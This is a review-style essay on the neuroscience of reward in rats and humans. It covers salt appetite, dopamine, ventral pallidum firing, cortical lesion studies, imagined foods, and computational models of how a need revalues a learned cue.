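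Experimenters try to measure "liking" without requiring effort from the animal. They squirt a solution into a rat's mouth, so it doesn't have to seek the taste, and score its reactions. They can also measure how fast a rat licks up small, free amounts of sugar water. These measures do not show what a rat feels, but they can change when approach and effort do not.

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson argue that "wanting" comes from large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, while "liking" comes from smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the Dead Sea experiment.)

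### Neurons that fire to salt and to its cue

A neuron that fires when a rat tastes sugar may be responding to the sweetness or to the pleasure. In *Ventral Pallidum Firing Codes Hedonic Reward*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2006) used salt to separate the two, because a lack of sodium turns the same strong taste from disgusting to pleasant. They recorded from the ventral pallidum. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, a review, summarises this research as showing that neurons there normally fire vigorously to sugar but not to very salty water, while in rats with a salt appetite they fire to salt much as they do to sugar.

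These neurons were responding to salt already in the mouth. In 2009 Tindell and colleagues tested whether a cue for salt could have the same effect before the rats had tasted salt in their new condition. According to Zhang and colleagues, who include Tindell, rats with normal sodium levels first learned that one tone signalled a squirt of solution three times as salty as seawater, another signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing. The researchers then used the same drugs as in the Dead Sea experiment to give the rats their first salt appetite. They played each tone several times without any solution while recording from the ventral pallidum.

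| Tone | Firing with normal sodium | Firing in the first sodium shortage, before retasting |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | low | high, at least equal to the sugar tone |
| Sugar | high | high, no further increase |
| Nothing | low | low |

This design includes a comparison that the Fos experiment lacked, since no group in that experiment saw the salt lever without the need. Here the salt tone had little effect without the need, and the need did not increase firing to the other tones. The increase therefore required both the salt tone and the need, at least in the ventral pallidum.

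Tindell and colleagues interpret the firing as "wanting", but the 2006 study had linked firing in the same region to "liking". The review also reports that an opioid drug injected into one part of the ventral pallidum increases "liking" reactions, and that killing or silencing cells there makes rats react to sweet tastes with disgust. The neurons might therefore have fired to the salt tone because the rats anticipated a pleasant taste.

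Zhang and colleagues also point out that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so low firing to the salt tone during training could accompany either dislike or indifference. In addition, a tone gives a rat nothing to approach. The recordings show that the brain's response to the cue changed before the rats tasted the salt again, but only the lever experiment shows that a cue for disgusting salt became attractive.

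### Raising a cue's pull with drugs

Some of the same researchers used amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, to try to separate "wanting" from both prediction and pleasure. Their rats learned that an early cue was followed by a late cue, and then immediately by sugar. The early cue gave the rats the most new information, since it predicted everything that followed. The late cue provoked the most eagerness, as shown by the rats poking their noses into the sugar dish much more often during it. "Liking" should have been greatest when the sugar arrived.

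After training, some rats received repeated large doses of amphetamine and then waited a month. Such doses can leave the dopamine system lastingly over-responsive, an effect called sensitisation. The researchers then recorded from the ventral pallidum with and without a fresh dose. Both sensitisation and a fresh dose shifted the neurons' response towards the late cue, and the two together shifted it further. If the drug had strengthened the rats' predictions, the response to the early cue should have grown most, and if it had increased their pleasure, the response to the sugar should have grown most.

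Unlike the rats in the salt experiment, these rats received sugar during the recordings, so they had some chance to learn about it again. But if they learned from prediction errors, the sugar would have had to seem better than expected, and the drug did not selectively increase the response to sugar. The larger effect on the late cue also fits the finding that when a need changes, behaviour close to the outcome changes first.

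Aitken, Greenfield and Wassum (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens core dopamine signaling tracks the need-based motivational value*, cite two studies that measured effort by lever pressing. In both, stimulating dopamine in the nucleus accumbens made a reward cue increase pressing more than it otherwise would. Mahler and Berridge (2009) found that stimulating opioid receptors in the central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, also strengthened attraction to a cue and concentrated it on the cue that was already dominant.

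In all these cases, the drugs amplified "wanting" for something the rats already enjoyed. The results show that learning does not fix how strongly a cue attracts a rat, but they leave open whether a drug could make a rat want something it had always disliked.

### What remains when dopamine is blocked

Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, tried the opposite manipulation by giving rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. In a transfer test with 16 rats, a sound paired with sugar water normally increased both lever pressing and visits to the place where the sugar water was delivered. When the rats were injected with flupenthixol, the sound increased neither. The drug also made the rats less active overall, but how much a rat pressed before the sound did not reliably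 predict how strongly it responded to the sound, so reduced activity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

A second experiment measured approach, palatability and incentive learning in the same animals. The rats, which had gone only three hours without food, learned to perform two actions in order to earn sugar water, one after the other. The researchers chose this sequence because, as in Balleine's experiments, the first action depends on incentive learning and cues have little effect on it.

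The rats then received free sugar water in two sessions, one after the usual 3 hours without food and one after 23 hours, when they were much hungrier than in training. Before these sessions, 16 rats received flupenthixol and another 16 received a dummy injection. The day after each session, the researchers measured the first action in a drug-free extinction test.

| Measure | Effect of greater hunger, dummy injection | Effect of greater hunger, flupenthixol |
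|---|---|---|
| Visits to the sugar-water port | more | fewer |
| Licking speed | faster | faster |
| First action the next day | more | more |

Blocking dopamine receptors prevented hunger from increasing approach, but hungry rats still found sugar water more palatable. Incentive learning also still occurred, since the rats worked harder for sugar water the next day.

The evidence that flupenthixol had no effect on licking or incentive learning is moderate. Wassum and colleagues calculated that their data were 3.4 to 3.9 times as likely if the drug had no effect as if it had one. They also tested the rats soon after the injection, when the drug may not have reached its full effect. "Liking" might depend slightly on dopamine but be harder to disrupt.

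Incentive learning seems to need opioids. In 2009, Wassum and colleagues found that it involves mu-opioid receptors in the basolateral amygdala. They could also separate this learning from the expression of palatability. A rat's improved reaction to a taste is therefore not enough to make the rat work harder, because another process has to carry the new value over to the action.

These results help explain why the salt lever could attract rats at once while thirsty rats had to drink sugar water before working more for it. A cue's attractiveness and an outcome's learned value depend on partly different brain chemistry. But Wassum and colleagues' cues had always signalled something pleasant, so their experiments cannot show that dopamine is necessary when a cue turns from bad to good. Cone and colleagues found no burst of dopamine in response to a salt cue in that situation. The two findings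 are compatible because flupenthixol also blocks the effects of the steady background level of dopamine, which a cue may need to become attractive.

### Hunger, dopamine and effort

Aitken and colleagues recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of eight rats while changes in hunger altered the value of food cues. While hungry, the rats first learned that one sound signalled sugar water and another signalled pellets. They then learned to press a lever for a third food, a grape-flavoured carbohydrate drink. They took the transfer tests after either 18 or 3 hours without food, and they had never consumed any of the three foods after the shorter period.

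When the rats were hungry, both sounds triggered dopamine release, but only the sugar sound increased pressing. When they were fuller, the dopamine response was much smaller and neither sound increased pressing. This change occurred without the rats tasting the foods again, whereas Balleine's full rats had kept pressing for pellets until they had eaten some while full.

The contrast is imperfect. Aitken and colleagues' rats also pressed less when no sound was playing, although they had never had the grape drink while full. The box may have acted as a cue, or lower general drive may have made them less active. Satiety was also already familiar to them, and a general loss of interest in food could explain the smaller dopamine response even if they expected no particular food.

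Dopamine release at a cue was not enough to make the rats press more. The pellet sound triggered dopamine release but reduced pressing, perhaps because the rats had learned that it meant no sugar water was coming. Among hungry rats, a larger dopamine response to the sugar sound went with a larger increase in pressing (a correlation of 0.53). But this calculation used 16 data points from eight rats, each tested twice when hungry, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

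### Salt that the rats remembered as disgusting

Berridge (2023) offers the boldest interpretation of the salt result in *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*. Berridge accepts that desire usually matches predicted gain, so closely that some researchers define desire as predicted gain, but argues that the two have different mechanisms and can separate completely. On this view, an animal could want something that it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad.

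Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of value. Remembered utility is how good an outcome was in the past, and predicted utility is how good the animal expects it to be. Decision utility is how strongly the animal pursues it, and experienced utility is how good it turns out to be. When the salt lever first attracted the rats, strong salt had negative remembered utility but positive decision utility. Its experienced utility was mostly positive too, as the rats discovered later that day.

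The dispute is about predicted utility, or how good or bad the rats expected the salt to be. If rats expect an outcome to be as good or bad as it was before, then these rats pursued the salt while expecting it to disgust them. But their "liking" reactions to the lever before they tasted the salt again suggest that they didn't expect disgust, since rats expecting disgust should have gaped.

Robinson and Berridge attribute both the rats' attraction to the lever and these "liking" reactions to a memory of saltiness that the new need gave a positive value. Someone who thinks desire follows predicted pleasure could accept almost all of this and say that the rats' prediction had been updated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that "wanting" can differ from remembered value, but much weaker evidence that it can differ from the value a rat currently expects.

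The timing of the behaviour supports Berridge's case only slightly. The rats approached the lever before they showed any visible sign of expected pleasure, but a rat may anticipate a pleasant taste for several seconds and lick only when the taste is about to arrive.

Better support comes from rats that failed to work for salt. If sodium-depleted rats generally expected salt to be good now, they should have used that expectation to choose actions that had produced sodium, but Dickinson and Nicholas found almost no sign of this. Robinson and Berridge take such failures as evidence that the cue's pull and a decision about what to do rely on different information. However, this compares different experiments, and the rats that had to work were further from the outcome and had learned about milder salt.

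A single experiment could combine the two tests. Rats could learn that a lever signals strong salt and, separately, that pushing a joystick left brings a squirt of the same salt and pushing it right brings a different solution. Because the joystick would signal both solutions equally, its appearance could not bias the rats toward either direction. If newly salt-depleted rats approached the lever but did not favour the salt direction, the lever would have become attractive without any change in the expectation that guides choice. If they favoured the salt direction before tasting the salt again, the simpler explanation would be that they had updated their prediction.

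Rolls takes a view closer to that simpler explanation in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Rolls treats liking and wanting as normally two aspects of one goal value, and a need such as hunger changes the value of both the taste and the sight of food. Liking and wanting can differ in strength without being separate. For example, if a cue signals a 50% chance of juice worth 1, the expected value is 0.5 before the outcome, but the juice is worth 1 when it arrives. The salt result fits this view well, since the rats' "wanting" and "liking" both became positive.

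The disagreement is partly about definitions. Rolls defines wanting as willingness to act to obtain a reward and liking by ratings of pleasantness. Berridge's "wanting" is the pull of a cue, which need not guide a considered action. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a philosophical paper, gives an example where the answer depends on the definition. Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. On one theory, which ties desire to what the reward system would respond to, she had desired frog legs all along. In that sense, a sodium-depleted rat might desire salt before it saw the lever. In Berridge's sense, Marge did not "want" frog legs until she had tasted them, whereas the rat "wanted" the salt before it had ever liked it.

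*Pleasure and Desire*, a philosophy post, argues that desire has to be explained in terms of pleasure, and distinguishes enjoying something now from taking pleasure in something to come. The salt experiment does not refute this view because, although the rats had never enjoyed strong salt, their "liking" reactions to the lever may have been a form of anticipatory pleasure.

### Rats that seek a painful shock

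Berridge's other main example is "wanting" something that is predicted to hurt. This avoids the ambiguity of the salt experiment, because the painful outcome should not become pleasant. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used laser light to activate neurons in the central amygdala whenever rats encountered an electrified rod. The rats repeatedly touched the rod and sought out cues associated with the shocks.

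Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more selective stimulation. The laser came on when a rat was within 2 cm of the rod. Over the first three days, control rats, which lacked the light-sensitive protein, averaged 1.75 shocks a day and soon avoided the rod. Rats in which the laser activated neurons with D1 dopamine receptors averaged 14.5 shocks a day. In another test, these rats climbed over a barrier and touched the rod about ten times in 20 minutes, compared with once or twice for the control rats.

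The rats may have accepted the shocks because the laser itself was rewarding, and about 60% of them did work for the laser alone. But D1 rats that would not work for it had still received about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for those that would. This is useful evidence against that explanation, although it comes from only four rats, and seven more in a group that received less selective stimulation.

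When the researchers turned the laser off on the fourth day, the D1 rats received only about two shocks. Nguyen and Berridge conclude that the attraction depended on the state of the brain at the time. But control rats had received about three shocks on their first day before learning to stay away, so the D1 rats could have learned just as quickly, once the laser was off, that the rod was unpleasant. How they approached the rod before the first shock that day would be a better test than the total number of shocks.

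The stimulation could also have made the shocks less frightening or less painful. Warlow and colleagues found that similar stimulation increased defensive reactions when paired with fear learning, so a general reduction in fear is unlikely. It is harder to rule out, based on the rats' behaviour towards the rod, that the stimulation changed how the shocks felt.

If the shocks still hurt, the rod experiments are stronger evidence than the salt experiment that a rat can be attracted to something without expecting to enjoy it. But a laser produced that attraction, and no natural need is known to make a rat seek pain in this way. Sodium deficiency made salt both more attractive and more pleasant, so a rat that followed its "wanting" to the lever would usually have enjoyed what it found.

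## Which parts of the brain supply a value never experienced

A rat that is short of sodium for the first time has no memory of strong salt tasting good, so something other than memory must give the salt its new value. The system that detects the shortage is the obvious candidate. People can also judge things they have never tried, such as an unfamiliar dish, and they are unlikely to have evolved a value for each one. The two cases seem to depend on different parts of the brain.

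### From the blood to the taste of salt

Angiotensin II, one of the two hormones that rise when sodium runs low, acts on the subfornical organ and a few similar structures that respond to hormones in the blood. According to Stouffer, infusing angiotensin II into the brain makes rats drink more salt solution and more water, but not more potassium chloride or ammonium chloride. The other hormone, aldosterone, acts on receptors spread widely through the brain. It strengthens the effect of angiotensin and makes oxytocin-releasing neurons in the hypothalamus suppress salt appetite less.

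The effects of damage to the subfornical organ are less clear. In one experiment, sodium-depleted rats with this damage drank less salt solution than other rats for two hours but about as much over the next twenty. In another, damaged rats drank a normal amount of salt solution if they had received plenty of water beforehand. The subfornical organ may therefore matter more for thirst than for salt appetite, or other sites may be able to take over its role.

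The need also changes how the brain responds to salt at the first stages of taste processing. Signals from the tongue go first to the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the hindbrain. In 2000 McCaughey and Scott recorded from neurons there while hormones gave rats a salt appetite. The neurons most sensitive to salt responded less to strong salt solutions than before, and most of the neurons sensitive to sugar responded more. Strong salt therefore produced activity more like the response to sugar, which fits the change in the rats' facial reactions. Other researchers had already found a similar change in the parabrachial nucleus, the next relay. These changes may be part of the innate evaluation rule for salt in the mouth.

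A rat also has to respond to the changed taste by drinking, which seems to require the central amygdala. Stouffer describes an experiment in which researchers squirted salt solution into rats' mouths. Normal rats swallowed more when short of sodium, but rats with damage to the central amygdala did not, although they still rejected bitter quinine and accepted sugar. In a separate study, rats with this damage made normal facial reactions to salt, so they could apparently still taste it.

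Sodium need also affects downstream circuits involved in motivation. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* lists changes in how the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the dopamine system respond to the taste of sodium. How the shortage affects dopamine neurons is less certain. Dayan and Berridge note that hormones and other chemical signals of hunger and stress act on these neurons, so signals of sodium need might do the same. But Verharen and colleagues found no more Fos in the ventral tegmental area of sodium-depleted rats than in that of normal rats. The need may change how dopamine neurons respond to salt without making them much more active overall.

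Sodium depletion can also cause lasting changes in the brain. Stouffer cites a 2002 study in which rats that had been short of sodium had neurons with more branches and more spines (small outgrowths that receive signals) in the shell of the nucleus accumbens. This growth might strengthen later responses to salt, but it could not have prepared a rat for its first shortage.

### Switching the appetite on

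In 2019 Sangjun Lee, Yuki Oka and colleagues used light to activate a group of neurons in the pre-locus coeruleus, an area of the mouse hindbrain. Activating the neurons made the mice consume salt eagerly, even from a piece of rock salt, and inhibiting them reduced salt intake. Tasting salt quietened the neurons quickly, which helps explain why a rat's appetite for salt falls before much sodium has reached its blood.

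The mice in these tests had salt in front of them, so the results concern the response to salt itself. The results do not show whether the same neurons could make a mouse approach a cue it had learned to avoid.

The drugs in the Dead Sea experiment changed the response to a learned cue, but they acted too widely for Robinson and Berridge to tell which part of the system made the lever attractive.

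Activating only the hindbrain neurons in rats with plenty of sodium would be more informative. The rats would first learn, as in the Dead Sea experiment, that a lever signals disgusting salt, and would then see the lever again without tasting salt. If they approached it, activity in these neurons would be enough to give the cue a new value. If they avoided the lever but eagerly drank salt solution when given it, the cue's new value would have to depend on something else, perhaps the action of the hormones on the amygdala or accumbens.

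### How a lever could reach the same circuits

A lever has no taste, so the circuits that evaluate salt can affect a rat's response to the lever only through memory. Dayan and Berridge discuss a fairly simple way this could happen, based on Ivan Pavlov's old proposal of stimulus substitution. In this proposal, a cue that has been paired with an outcome enough times activates some of the brain regions that respond to the outcome itself. If the salt lever partly reactivates the neurons that respond to saltiness, the need for salt could change the effect of that activity just as it changes the effect of real salt. The rat would not have to work out separately that salt is now good for it.

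This would explain why the lever made rats lick their lips before any salt arrived. It also fits the finding that pigeons peck a lit key differently depending on whether it signals food or water. But the substitution is never complete. Dayan and Berridge give the example of a hungry rat that learns to expect food when another rat appears. It approaches and grooms the other rat but does not try to eat it.

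The thalamus relays taste signals to the cortex, and rats with damage to this relay usually fail to drink more salt solution when they are short of sodium. Stouffer reports that such rats did drink more if they had tasted salt solution before the damage, in some cases for only 30 seconds, and if the salt was still in the same place. The rats seem to have remembered where the salt was and used that memory when they needed it.

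Stouffer's own experiments used the salt and water compartments described earlier. They trace the memory of a place to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and to the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Damage to the pathway through the entorhinal cortex impaired the preference of rats that had learned about salt before they needed it. Damage to the fimbria-fornix, another pathway into the hippocampus, impaired the preference of rats that had already been short of sodium during training. An expectation of salt and a cached value for a place therefore seem to depend on partly separate circuits.

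Stouffer also temporarily silenced the ventral (lower) hippocampus during the test. Sodium-depleted rats then preferred the water side, as if they did not need salt. They evidently remembered something about the compartments, because they still had a preference. The ventral hippocampus may therefore be where the current need influences which memory guides the rat.

It is less likely that every learned cue depends on this circuit. Stouffer cites experiments from the early 1980s in which rats with hippocampal damage still learned something useful by exploring an empty maze. A lever that comes out a few seconds before a squirt of salt is also a simpler cue than a compartment with its own floor, walls and smell, and learning about it may depend less on the hippocampus.

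### Rats without a neocortex

The neocortex, the large outer part of a mammal's brain, is involved in perception, planning and much of what an animal learns about the world. If the neocortex supplies salt's new value, rats without one should not respond to a new sodium shortage.

Rats without a neocortex still respond to salt in the mouth. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, removed either the whole neocortex or only its sensory areas, including the taste area. Both groups drank more salt solution when short of sodium.

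Hunger can affect the response to a taste with even less of the brain. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose brainstem they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. When hungry, these rats swallowed a taste that they rejected when full, but they did not learn to reject a taste that had been followed by illness. The brainstem alone can therefore adjust a reaction to food according to need, but it cannot learn that a food is harmful. Sodium need may require more of the brain than hunger does, since damage to the central amygdala prevented sodium-depleted rats from swallowing more salt.

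None of these rats had to remember a cue. The study that comes closest to testing this is Wirsig and Grill (1982), *Contribution of the rat's neocortex to ingestive control*, but descriptions of it conflict. Dayan and Berridge cite it as evidence that rats without a neocortex can revalue what they have learned when they get a new salt appetite, and infer that this does not require the cortex. Steven Byrnes replied that the rats had not been tested on whether they would seek salt from memory alone, let alone from an unpleasant memory.

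Byrnes (2020) has a theoretical reason to doubt Dayan and Berridge's conclusion. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* divides the brain into a system centred on the neocortex, which learns a model of the world and chooses actions, and a subcortical system, which issues rewards. On this view, the first system learns the connection between a lever and salt. Byrnes therefore expects rats without a neocortex to fail the Dead Sea test, and is even more confident that rats also missing the hippocampus would fail.

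Stouffer's account of Wirsig and Grill's study supports Dayan and Berridge on the main point. The study used Krieckhaus and Wolf's bar-pressing task, which ends with a test without salt, so the rats had to rely on memory. Damage to the neocortex did not disrupt their learning about salt, whether the researchers operated before or after training. Rats can therefore learn the connection without the damaged tissue, and the memory need not be stored there.

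But Byrnes is right that this task differs from the Dead Sea test. Rats in this task learn about the salt while thirsty, when they will work for a weak solution, so the memory is not unpleasant. They also press a bar they have already pressed many times, whereas the Dead Sea rats approached an object they had always avoided. Making a mildly good memory better may require less of the brain than reversing a strong aversion.

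According to Stouffer, the operations destroyed most of the neocortex but spared the areas furthest back, including the entorhinal and perirhinal cortex. Anatomists do not usually count the entorhinal cortex as neocortex, so Dayan and Berridge could fairly say the rats had lost their neocortex. But their conclusion that cortex in general is unnecessary goes further than the evidence, because the rats kept an area that Stouffer later found important for remembering where salt had been. The results do suggest that a rat can respond to a remembered source of salt without the orbitofrontal cortex, which is at the front of the brain, far from the spared areas.

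Researchers could settle the remaining disagreement by repeating the Dead Sea experiment with three groups of rats: one with the neocortex removed, one with damage to the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, and one with both procedures. Byrnes's view implies that all three groups should keep avoiding the lever, or at least not approach it. If the rats without only the neocortex approached it, the change from disgust to attraction would not depend on the neocortex.

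### Values that depend on the cortex

Rats seem to need the cortex more when they choose an action based on the remembered value of its outcome. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) examined rats with damage to the taste area of the cortex. These rats learned normally to press a lever and pull a chain for food pellets or a maltodextrin solution. Normal rats work less for a food after eating their fill of it. The damage weakened this effect in an extinction test, with no food delivered, but not when the rats could taste the food. They apparently had trouble remembering the food's new value when it was absent.

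This seems to conflict with Wirsig and Grill's result, since their rats also pressed a bar in an extinction test. But Dickinson and Nicholas found that rats press for salt mainly because the box has become a cue for salt, not because they know what pressing produces. Rats without a neocortex could press for the same reason, without needing a cortical memory of the outcome's value.

The orbitofrontal cortex seems to be important when an animal has to infer a cue's value by connecting separate memories. As evidence, Dayan and Berridge cite a 2012 study by Joshua Jones and colleagues. Rats first heard one sound followed by another, with no food. Later they heard the second sound alone, followed by food. When the rats then heard the first sound again, they went to look for food, although that sound had never been paired with it. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during this test stopped the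 rats from looking for food after the first sound, but not after the second.

The rats had never experienced the value they inferred for that sound, but they had eaten and enjoyed the food it led them to expect. To infer the value, they had to make a new connection between two things they had learned. In the Dead Sea experiment, the rats had already experienced the connection between lever and salt at least 50 times, but the value of the salt was new. This difference may explain why the orbitofrontal cortex was necessary for inferring the sound's value but perhaps not in the Dead Sea experiment.

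### Judging a food from its ingredients

Someone who has never eaten tea jelly faces a different problem in valuing it. The need, tea and jelly are all familiar, but the combination of tea and jelly is new. Dayan and Berridge point to a 2013 experiment in which Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied how people value such foods.

The researchers invented 13 food combinations, including tea jelly, beetroot custard and an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Nineteen volunteers saw the foods but did not taste or smell them. As the volunteers chose between pairs of the foods in a brain scanner, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, rose with the value of the food they chose, which the researchers measured afterwards in an auction. This showed where brain activity reflected the value but not how the volunteers had arrived at it.

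To find out, the researchers used repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less strongly if they have just been active. If imagining tea jelly reactivates a memory of tea, it should produce less activity after the person has just imagined tea than after they have just imagined avocado.

Each person worked with two of the new foods and their four ingredients. The researchers chose ingredients the person liked, and the person tasted them before the scan. Each person also learned two abstract shapes for each of the six foods, reaching about 98% accuracy by the end of training. In the scanner, each shape was a signal to imagine the taste and feel of its food. Because the shapes for tea and tea jelly did not look alike, visual similarity could not explain a reduction in activity.

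| Comparison | Medial prefrontal cortex | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|
| New food after its own ingredient, compared with an unrelated ingredient | less activity | less activity |
| Ingredient after its partner (tea after jelly), compared with an unrelated ingredient | less activity | no reliable difference |

These results come from the first of three blocks of trials. The second row is more surprising because tea and jelly were not associated before the experiment. Imagining them as one food seems to have linked the two memories. The effect was also larger in people who valued the new foods more highly, even after the researchers controlled for how much each person valued the ingredients. The correlation was 0.51 in the medial prefrontal cortex and 0.60 in the hippocampus, but with only nineteen people, the true correlations could be much weaker or stronger.

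The names of the foods might explain the reduced activity. "Tea jelly" contains the word "tea", so a person who has just thought of tea might show less activity simply because the same word or idea is repeated. A second group of nineteen people makes this less likely. They learned the same names and shapes but had also tasted each new food once, and they showed less repetition suppression between a new food and its ingredients. The difference was clear in the hippocampus but just missed the usual statistical threshold in the medial prefrontal cortex. If the shared words had caused the whole effect, a single taste should not have reduced it.

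The effect also became smaller in the later blocks for people who had never tasted the foods, although they still imagined the foods accurately and became faster at it. Barron and colleagues suggest that after imagining tea jelly several times, people had formed a separate memory of it and no longer needed to combine tea and jelly to imagine it. If so, imagining an outcome can partly replace experiencing it.

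Scans of this kind show that activity in these regions correlates with combining memories, but not that the regions are necessary for it. Later research has shown in more detail what the regions represent. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* discusses the tea jelly result alongside an experiment in which people learned sequences of locations on a grid. Activity in the front of the medial frontal cortex first reflected the distances between locations. When distance stopped mattering, it reflected how often one location followed another. Activity in the back of the orbitofrontal cortex continued to track the exact order of the rewarded sequence. The medial region therefore seems better suited to building a new value from whichever relationships currently matter.

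A food can also be broken down into its nutrients. In a doctoral dissertation, Logan Cross found that a weighted sum of nutrients describes how people value foods:

value = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

A food's value can be estimated by multiplying the amount of each nutrient, n, by how much a person values it, w, and adding the results. With invented numbers, someone who gives fat a weight of 2 and sugar a weight of 1 would value a food with three units of fat and two of sugar at 8, even without having eaten it. Cross found that the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex represented the nutrients, while both the outer and inner parts represented the overall value. This sum could provide a first estimate for a new food, but it wouldn't account for two good ingredients tasting bad together.

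### Where each kind of value runs out

The salt circuits can give a rat a strong new motivation the first time it needs salt, but they work only for the few needs they evolved to serve. The rat must also have learned which cue comes with salt. Combining known parts works for a far wider range of outcomes, including foods that no ancestor ever ate. But the parts must already have values, and in Barron and colleagues' experiment those values were all positive. A rat that combined memories of disgusting salt would not learn that salt had become good unless its current need had already changed the value of saltiness.

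The thirst experiments fall between these cases. Dickinson and Dawson's rats were familiar with thirst, sweetness and water, but they did not act as if they had inferred that sugar water would quench their thirst. The rats that adjusted at once to much weaker sugar water may have made a simple inference like this, or may just have generalised from one drink to a similar one.

It is also unclear whether people who imagine a new food use the current value of its ingredients or a remembered one. The decline that Barron and colleagues found suggests a test in which researchers let people eat jelly until they are tired of it and then ask how much they want tea jelly. People who have just begun to imagine tea jelly should want it less, because they would still be building its value from that of jelly, while people who have imagined it many times might rely on a separate memory of tea jelly and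 want it as much as before.

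## How well each account of value explains the results

In a simplified example, a rat with normal sodium has learned that one lever signals strong salt, worth −2, another signals sucrose, worth +2, and a third signals nothing, worth 0. The rat's sodium then suddenly runs low. To match the Dead Sea result, an account has to predict that the salt lever's value rises from −2 to about +2 before the rat tastes salt again, while the other two values stay the same. An ordinary cached value fails because it stays at −2 until the next squirt of salt.

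A good account must also explain why thirsty rats needed to drink sugar water before they worked more for it, and why actions close to the outcome changed first. Some accounts that easily explain the salt results have trouble with the thirst results because they predict that every change is immediate.

### Adjusting a stored value

Zhang and colleagues keep the cached value and adjust it when the cue reappears. They calculate the cue's pull, Ṽ, as

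Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

where V(sₜ₊₁) is the cached value of the next situation and γ is the discount factor. The term r̃ is the immediate reward after an adjustment by kappa (κ), a positive number that represents the rat's bodily state. Kappa is 1 if the need is the same as in training, above 1 if the need has grown and below 1 if it has shrunk. The adjustment takes one of two forms:

multiplying: r̃ = κrₜ

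adding: r̃ = rₜ + log κ

Multiplying a learned value by kappa works for food that a rat already likes and wants more when hungry. But no positive kappa can make the salt lever's value of −2 positive. A kappa of 55 gives −110, and a kappa of 0.01 gives −0.02. Adding the natural logarithm of kappa solves this problem. The logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the lever's value rises from −2 to about +2.

Zhang and colleagues reject a negative kappa, which would also make −2 positive, because it would reverse the order of similar outcomes. Suppose three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting solution the best. Adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest solution remains the best. They consider keeping the order more realistic, since the best outcome in a group often stays the best when a change of need makes the whole group better or worse.

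The other two levers cause more difficulty. This table shows the results of applying a kappa of 55 to all three levers, and then to the salt lever alone.

| Lever | Value from training | Multiplying, all levers | Adding, all levers | Adding, salt lever only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −2 | −110 | +2 | +2 |
| Sucrose | +2 | +110 | +6 | +2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 |

Only the last column matches the behavior of the Dead Sea rats, which approached the sucrose lever as before and still ignored the third lever. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own kappa, which acts mainly on that appetite's outcomes and cues. But a cached value does not record that the lever signals salt, so the model cannot use it to determine which lever's value the salt kappa should change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet solve this problem.

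Dayan and Berridge argue that the formula implicitly assumes the rat knows a lot about the world. The rat has to know which outcome is coming and which situation will follow. It also has to separate the immediate reward from the total, although a cached value combines them. The right kappa depends on the rat's need during training as well as its present need. Berridge worked on both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier model.

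The formula also does not specify the size of kappa. With a kappa of 7, the salt lever would have a value of about −0.05, and the rat would presumably ignore it. The model can describe an observed reversal, but it does not predict whether a given sodium shortage will produce one.

The kappa account makes one distinctive prediction, because kappa changes only the immediate reward. Suppose a tone always comes before the salt lever, the lever's learned value is −2, and γ is 0.9. The tone brings no immediate reward, so its value is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8, and the new need does not change that value. The rat should therefore be put off by the tone and then attracted to the lever a moment later. This resembles the finding that behaviour close to the outcome changes first. It also fits the amphetamine experiment, in which the drug increased the response to the late cue rather than the early one.

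The cached-value model cannot explain why drinking sugar water in a different cage, days before training, affected how hard rats later worked for it. That drink did not follow a lever press, so it could not have changed the cached value of pressing.

### Predicting the outcome and evaluating it again

Dayan and Berridge propose that the rat predicts what is coming and then works out its value under the current need. They call this a model-based calculation, because it uses a model of which events follow which. Leaving out the discount factor, their equation is

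V(sₜ, m) = r(sₜ, m) + Σ T(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) r(sₜ₊₁, m) + Σ T²(sₜ, sₜ₊₂) r(sₜ₊₂, m) + …

Here m is the current need, and r(s, m) is how much the outcome in situation s is worth under that need. T is the probability of moving from one situation to another in one step, and T² is the probability of doing so in two. Each sum is over all possible next situations.

In the example, the salt lever delivers a squirt of salt with probability 1. If salt is worth −2 with normal sodium and +2 in a shortage, the lever's value changes from 1 × −2 to 1 × +2. The sucrose lever delivers sucrose, which is worth +2 in both conditions, and the third lever delivers nothing. The calculation therefore changes only the salt lever's value, without a separate step to decide which cue the shortage affects.

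Other evidence suggests that animals predict which outcome will occur, not only its value. If a light already signals a reward, an animal usually learns little about a tone added to the light, because it already expects the reward. Dayan and Berridge cite a 2011 study in which animals learned more about the added signal when a different reward of equal value replaced the original. Animals that predicted only value would have had nothing new to learn.

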